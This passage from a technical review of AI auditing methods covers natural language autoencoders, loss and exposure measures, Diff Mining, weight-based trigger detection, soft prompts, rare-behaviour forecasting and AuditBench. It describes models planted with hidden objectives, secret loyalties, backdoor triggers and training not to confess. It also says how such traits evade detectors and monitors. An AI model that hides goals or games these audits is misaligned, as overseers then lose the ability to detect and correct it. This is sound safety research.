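By the end, the two NLAs differed by only 0.02 in FVE, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training by reward had raised the usual NLA's score while making its explanations less accurate. FVE also doesn't correctly rank NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but was far more accurate than either of these.

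One likely reason false text can lead to a good reconstruction is that the explanations still contained a few true parts. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. These words matter most for reconstruction, and an NLA trained on only the paragraph about them reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have followed a pattern. If the verbalizer always described recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" meant a recipe.

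Training did remove additions that served no purpose. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within the first 12% of training by reward, presumably because it took up space that the verbalizer could use to convey information. That reason doesn't apply to a false statement that helps identify the activation. These experiments used a single small model and only 20,000 documents, so the proportion of false claims may be quite different in larger NLAs.

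### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by distinguishing between identifying a state and describing what it does. Suppose a state is described as responding to words of regret, such as "sorry", and as representing the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part of that description identifies the state, and may be all that is needed to reconstruct it. The second part is about what the state does. If someone changed the second part to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, and the falsity of the new description would not itself affect the score.

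Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's own reconstructor acted as the reader and turned each explanation into a vector. It had two advantages over any human reader, because it had trained with the verbalizer and its output could be compared directly with the true activation.

The explanations identified activations very accurately. The success rate for matching an explanation to the correct one of 40 activations was 0.950, compared with 0.025 for guessing. In a second test, the explanation of the right activation did better than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons.

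Denamganaï then had another language model change one claim in each explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and leave nearly everything else alone. The original explanation beat the altered one only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval was 47% to 73%, so the reader may have been unable to tell them apart. The altered explanations still identified the right activation with a success rate of 94.9%.

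This is because the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the true activation, and changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Pythagoras' theorem is accurate enough at this scale, and it gives a new error of $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$ degrees, an increase of only 0.06 degrees.

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
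|---|---|
| One false claim in nearly the same words | 0.06° |
| Light rewording with every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different activation | 23.86° |

A true explanation in slightly different words therefore did more harm to the score than a false one in almost the same words.

Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. An auditor mainly wants to know about plans or motives, which a conversation may not reveal. The NLA could be better or worse at describing those. The false claims were also edits by another model, so they may differ from the errors a verbalizer makes on its own.

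Researchers can test an explanation of what a state does by changing the state and observing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked for an odd number but stated elsewhere that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers carried a penalty, reconstructed vectors from the old and new versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation changed the rhyme about half the time.

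Such experiments are much stronger evidence than FVE, because the model's behaviour could have contradicted the explanation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the first experiment proves a causal connection but doesn't establish whether the state is a belief about rewards or merely a representation of the instructions. They recommend that reports separate the identifying and descriptive parts of an explanation, and mark any description as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model supports it. This rule is sensible but hardest to follow for strategic deception and hidden goals, where an auditor often doesn't know what behaviour a correct description should predict.

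### Checking one claim at a time

An evaluator can measure how much each claim contributes to the reconstruction instead of scoring the whole explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) calls a claim grounded if replacing it with a false alternative makes the reconstruction clearly worse. On another NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the average reconstruction was 84% of the way from chance to perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded.

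The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction accuracy held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the general subject of the text. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation at all, since probes recovered them about a third as accurately as the general subject.

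Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code: the verbalizer's false wording carried information that only the reconstructor trained with it could use. This wording had little effect on a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. Larger NLAs show little sign of such codes so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï found that rewording by an outside model usually did little damage.

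Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims didn't solve the problem, because it learned to raise the reward by restructuring its sentences without grounding more claims. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, changes the model under study. RECAP trains that model with simple classifiers that must read chosen facts from its activations, so the model learns to store those facts in an accessible form. On the artificial stories, this raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.001 nats, and new NLAs then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly.

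The result was weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model, where a new verbalizer stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time. But a separate probe could check its claims. Given a true claim and a false one, the probe picked the true claim 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto put false claims into explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still picked the true claim 95% of the time, but without RECAP it did no better than chance. The developer has to choose in advance which content the model should keep readable, so the method is little help with behaviour that nobody suspects.

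### More information and a reward for accuracy

Part of the problem is that an NLA normally reads a single activation from one layer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) fed activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B to the verbalizer, together with a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, an AI judge also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The improved NLA did better on most of their tests and made substantially fewer false claims. When they applied the judge's reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged, which makes false claims easier to avoid.

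Some of these tests measured latent knowledge directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original passage. Its activations therefore contained information that it did not use when it answered from the passage. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer far more from the passages, so an NLA can reveal less about such a model in these tests.

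In the same study, results improved on every test during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how Qwen solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer gradually replaced this information with details that improved the reconstruction more. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest FVE would have got one that did worse on these two tasks than an earlier checkpoint.

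Long transcripts are another obstacle. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so applying it to each token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one explanation could cover many tokens. This worked for fabricated records, because signs of the fabrication were present throughout the invented passage and averaging reduced unrelated variation. It worked badly for a word that models had learned to conceal, because signs of the word appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply and averaging over more tokens weakened them.

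Where an earlier version of the model exists, subtracting its activations can help with both variance and dilution. A change that accounts for 0.1% of the variance in an activation could, in the ideal case, make up the whole difference. Paired comparison of losses has the same advantage. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original models' activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results on models the NLA had not seen. An NLA built for the original model usually worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining.

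### Use in production

Despite these problems, developers increasingly want to read activations because models' written output is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

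Anthropic already uses NLAs to investigate models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor its answer. Lindsey reports that the company now also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

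## Prediction scores aimed at a suspected behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can examine a model's log-probabilities on selected text instead of averaging them over all the held-out text. The aim is to select text with a large share of affected tokens, which is $\pi$ in the dilution rule. To choose this text well, the auditor must already know something, such as the subject or secret to test for, or have an extra resource, such as an earlier version of the model.

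### Splitting the held-out set

The simplest change is to report the loss separately for one kind of text. The auditor needs only the model's probabilities and a sample of that text.

In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) trained small models on gene activity in human cells. A tokenizer turns the activity of 18,080 genes in one cell into eight tokens, and the model predicts these tokens for a series of cells of the same type. The main validation set came from the same large atlas as the training data and covered many tissues and studies. The researchers also tracked the loss on a narrower set of control cells from a benchmark on how cells respond to interventions.

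The broad loss fell smoothly throughout training. The narrow loss dropped sharply over the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of the run and finished higher than it had started. This happened at every model size and amount of data. Sharipov and colleagues suggest that the varied atlas gradually displaced what the model had learned about the narrower group, but they did not test this.

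Adding a few of these cells to the broad set would hardly have helped, because averaging would have diluted their effect. If they made up 0.1% of the set, a 1-nat rise in their loss would raise the average by 0.001 nats, whereas one model's broad loss fell by about 0.5 nats during training.

### Loss on a subject removed from training

Developers can also use a subset loss to check whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. The training program ignored the model's predictions of those tokens and, in one version, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on data with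 whole documents removed.

They then measured loss on medical articles, on biology articles and on papers from other fields. Because a rise in medical loss is hard to interpret, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 7,000 times less than they had used. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

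Rathi and Radford also tested the models with questions, because medical loss alone could be misleading. If training ignores every medical token, the model gets no training in predicting them, so its medical loss could be high even if it learned some medicine from having those tokens as context. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. On common health questions, the models with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

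*DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pre-training, tests how easily the knowledge comes back by counting the tokens of medical text that a model needs in fine-tuning before its medical loss matches that of an unfiltered model. This test uses the same idea as excess description length. In *DETER*, filtering at the cutoff that best balanced the classifier's two kinds of error would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data, and earlier work had found that even a few such documents lower the loss quickly.

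Prediction scores are much stronger evidence about what a model knows than about how it behaves. If the correct dose of a drug could be any of 1,000 equally likely values, a model that doesn't know the dose will have a loss of about 6.9 nats on the number, compared with almost zero for a model that knows it. No prompt can get a model to state a fact it never learned and can't work out, unless the prompt supplies the fact. A high loss over many wordings is therefore good evidence that the fact is missing, provided the model also fails direct questions about it and is slow to relearn it.

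Deceit has no such list of facts. A model may be able to deceive even if it predicts fraudulent letters badly, because the skills involved, such as writing persuasively and keeping track of what a reader believes, are also useful for predicting many kinds of honest text. If it predicts the letters well, it can imitate fraudsters, but its loss doesn't show whether it would deceive its own users. Filtering can't settle this either, because emergent misalignment can produce harmful answers about matters that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

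### Scoring one suspected continuation

An auditor who knows the exact words of a suspected secret can score those words alone. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and others proposed a measure called exposure for this purpose. They inserted a made-up secret into the training text, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, and later compared the probability of the true digits with that of every alternative:

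$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible secrets, and the rank is the position of the true secret $s$ when all of them are ordered from most to least probable. A nine-digit secret has a billion candidates. If the true one ranks first, the exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 20 bits, and if it is halfway down, 1 bit.

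If the model never saw the secret, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of at least $k$ bits is $2^{-k}$. An exposure of at least 20 bits would occur by chance about once in a million tests.

The measure is sensitive because it depends on how the true number ranks among the candidates. The true number might have a probability of only one in a million, so sampling would almost never produce it. But the probabilities of a billion candidates add up to at most 1, so one in a million could easily be the highest. Carlini and colleagues found that such memorisation began early in training, while the held-out loss was still improving, so a developer watching for overfitting would not have noticed it.

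More recent tests check whether models have memorised real text. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and others gave open-weight models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability the models assigned to the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact continuation a probability of at least one half, which requires an average loss of no more than 0.014 nats per token. In 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and others had to make commercial models write the text out, and they recovered most of the same book from three of them.

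The planted protein sequences described earlier, which altered models predicted almost with certainty after the trigger, are another example of scoring a single continuation. In all these cases the auditor has the exact text to score. But a model can word harmful advice in countless ways, each very improbable, so a low probability for one version is little evidence about how likely the model is to give that advice in some form.

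### Comparing two models token by token

An auditor who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can compare the probabilities the two models give to every possible next word. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the word that came next. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in an article about tax from one in a billion to one in a million. The loss on the true next word changes by about a millionth of a nat, and the model will practically never write "chocolate" there. But the logit for "chocolate", the raw score from which the model calculates its probability, rises by 6.9 relative to the logits of the other words.

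Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these rises to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning:

1. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, they subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and note the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. They count how often each token appears among the 100, and list the most frequent.

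The method requires the full set of logits from both models and a shared tokenizer, but not access to the models' internals or any idea of what the behaviour might be.

One test used an open copy of the test model that put chocolate in recipes. The copy was built on Llama 3.3 70B, and its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. "AI" came first in the list from ordinary web pages and was among the 100 largest increases at about 60% of positions. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the beliefs, was among them at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. A random selection of 100 tokens from the vocabulary of about 128,000 would include any given token 0.08% of the time.

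Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The reference text affected which tokens appeared. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematical word problems produced "odds", which relates to a belief about how to write probabilities.

The researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, but an auditor would not. The list also included ordinary words such as "for" and "in", at nearly 8% of positions. Even a good clue such as "Kotlin" points only to a programming language, not to the belief that reward models penalise one feature of it. The list is more useful for deciding what to test next than as a finding.

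Julian Minder and others raise a serious objection to the test models. They argue that narrow fine-tuning leaves such an obvious trace that the models are unrealistically easy to audit. Kocher and colleagues partly answer this with a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. They mixed ordinary web text into its training data, up to twice the amount of cake text, and their method still found relevant words more often than an earlier method based on activations.

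Mixing in web text makes the trace fainter, but some models may leave hardly any trace. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on models with planted triggers. Diff Mining did as well as any of them on the standard versions. On versions also trained to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs, the telltale words dropped far down Diff Mining's list. A comparison on ordinary text can find a triggered behaviour only if the behaviour affects the model's predictions on that text.

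Comparing the models' weights, or parameters, avoids this requirement. The best weight-based method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested listed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, including those where Diff Mining did poorly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger instead. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of it, without running the suspect. In two small models, its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary planted triggers. Both studies also produced models that defeated their weight-based methods, so a clean result does not rule out a trigger.

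### Searching for the prompt

Another approach is to specify the behaviour and let an optimiser look for an input that produces it. This input can be a soft prompt, a series of vectors that replaces words and can have any values, not just those that stand for real tokens. The optimiser adjusts the vectors to lower the loss on examples of the target behaviour, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The auditor needs those examples and full access to the model.

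Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes the number of vectors as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is very easy to reach. These are the losses of a language model with 70 million parameters on two tasks:

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Repeating one token (nats) | Predicting chess moves (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
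| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 512 | – | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | – | 0.995 |

A soft prompt of four vectors was enough for near-perfect repetition. On chess, the loss kept falling until the prompt had hundreds of vectors, but even the best-scoring model in the experiment, which was somewhat larger, struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model may have had no real ability at chess, and that the soft prompt improved superficial features such as the format of the moves.

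The chess result shows how searching for a behaviour can end up teaching it to the model. Each vector in this model contains 512 numbers, so 512 vectors contain about 262,000, and the optimiser adjusted them on 28 million tokens of chess games. Those numbers can store plenty of new information, whereas Wang and colleagues' choice of a two-token opening added almost none. A soft prompt may also match no text that a user could type, so success with one doesn't prove that any ordinary prompt would work.

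Running the same search on a second model helps separate the two explanations. Nordby trained soft prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a small open model, predict web text like its base model again. With 64 vectors, the chat model's loss fell from 2.334 to 2.294 nats, below the base model's unprompted 2.310. The same treatment lowered the base model's loss to 2.285, so part of the gain came from adapting to the new text, and comparing with the unprompted base model overstates how much of the chat training was reversed. With both models prompted, the gap between them was about two-thirds smaller.

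A soft prompt could in principle also reveal a model that deliberately predicts text worse than it can. Nordby looked for prompts that improved prediction of the models' original training data and found none. But many searches stopped before converging, and longer prompts sometimes scored worse than shorter ones, so failure to find a prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

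A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test conversations may still appear among the millions that follow a model's release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless replies, even though one could have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the other a 1 in a billion chance.

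Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the highest value among $n$ queries. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test sample and extrapolate. In this invented example, $-\ln Q$ halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

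| Queries | $-\ln Q$ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but could still forecast that the worst query in 100,000 would produce it about once in seven attempts.

Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%. Jones and colleagues also use their forecasts to estimate this combined chance.

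Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would take far too long, so in most of their experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply, or of a key word within it, directly from the model's log-probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model. Like exposure, however, it doesn't account for other wordings of the same harmful information, so the calculated figure may differ from the real risk.

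In the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

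The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some very large errors are expected, because each forecast depends on only ten values and the highest probability in any set of queries is partly due to luck.

The method assumes that test queries resemble those in real use, and that the auditor can define the behaviour well enough to score it. It also needs the risk to increase gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A trigger that appears in one query in a million and has no effect on the rest would leave no sign in a sample of 1,000, so the extrapolated curve would miss it.

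### How often auditors succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours across the models, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

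An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the test model continued them as plain text, much as a base model would. The agent succeeded in more than 80% of these audits when the planted behaviour came from documents, which are also plain text.

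A related tool made the test model write the user's next message. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When these models wrote the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The predictions revealed both the trigger and the behaviour, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of one trained on example conversations.

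The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on them averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read activations sometimes helped on easier models but did slightly worse than chat on models with the stronger training.

The agent caused some of the failures. In two-thirds of the audits where it could use plain-text continuation without the helper model, it never tried the tool. Newer models may be better auditors. But these test models may also be easier to audit than real cases, because their developers planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this. Their study did not cover limited-parameter fine-tuning, natural language autoencoders or Diff Mining.

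Lamerton and Roger set auditors a harder task. Their models had a secret loyalty to one politician, but their ordinary chats barely differed from the original model's. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action only if the users already held extreme views and the action would benefit that politician. The auditors had different amounts of information and used five fixed methods, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its reply.

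| What the auditor knew | Detection rate by method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the conditions | 0–17% |

The first three rows cover 3,150 replies from seven versions of the model, and none revealed the loyalty. An automated auditing agent that held whole conversations did no better with the same information.

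When the agent knew both the politician and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models. However, the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, also gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, so the prompts may account for part of the result.

Access to the training data helped more than access to the model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of the training conversations for concerning content. This second model picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although more of its warnings were false alarms at that level.
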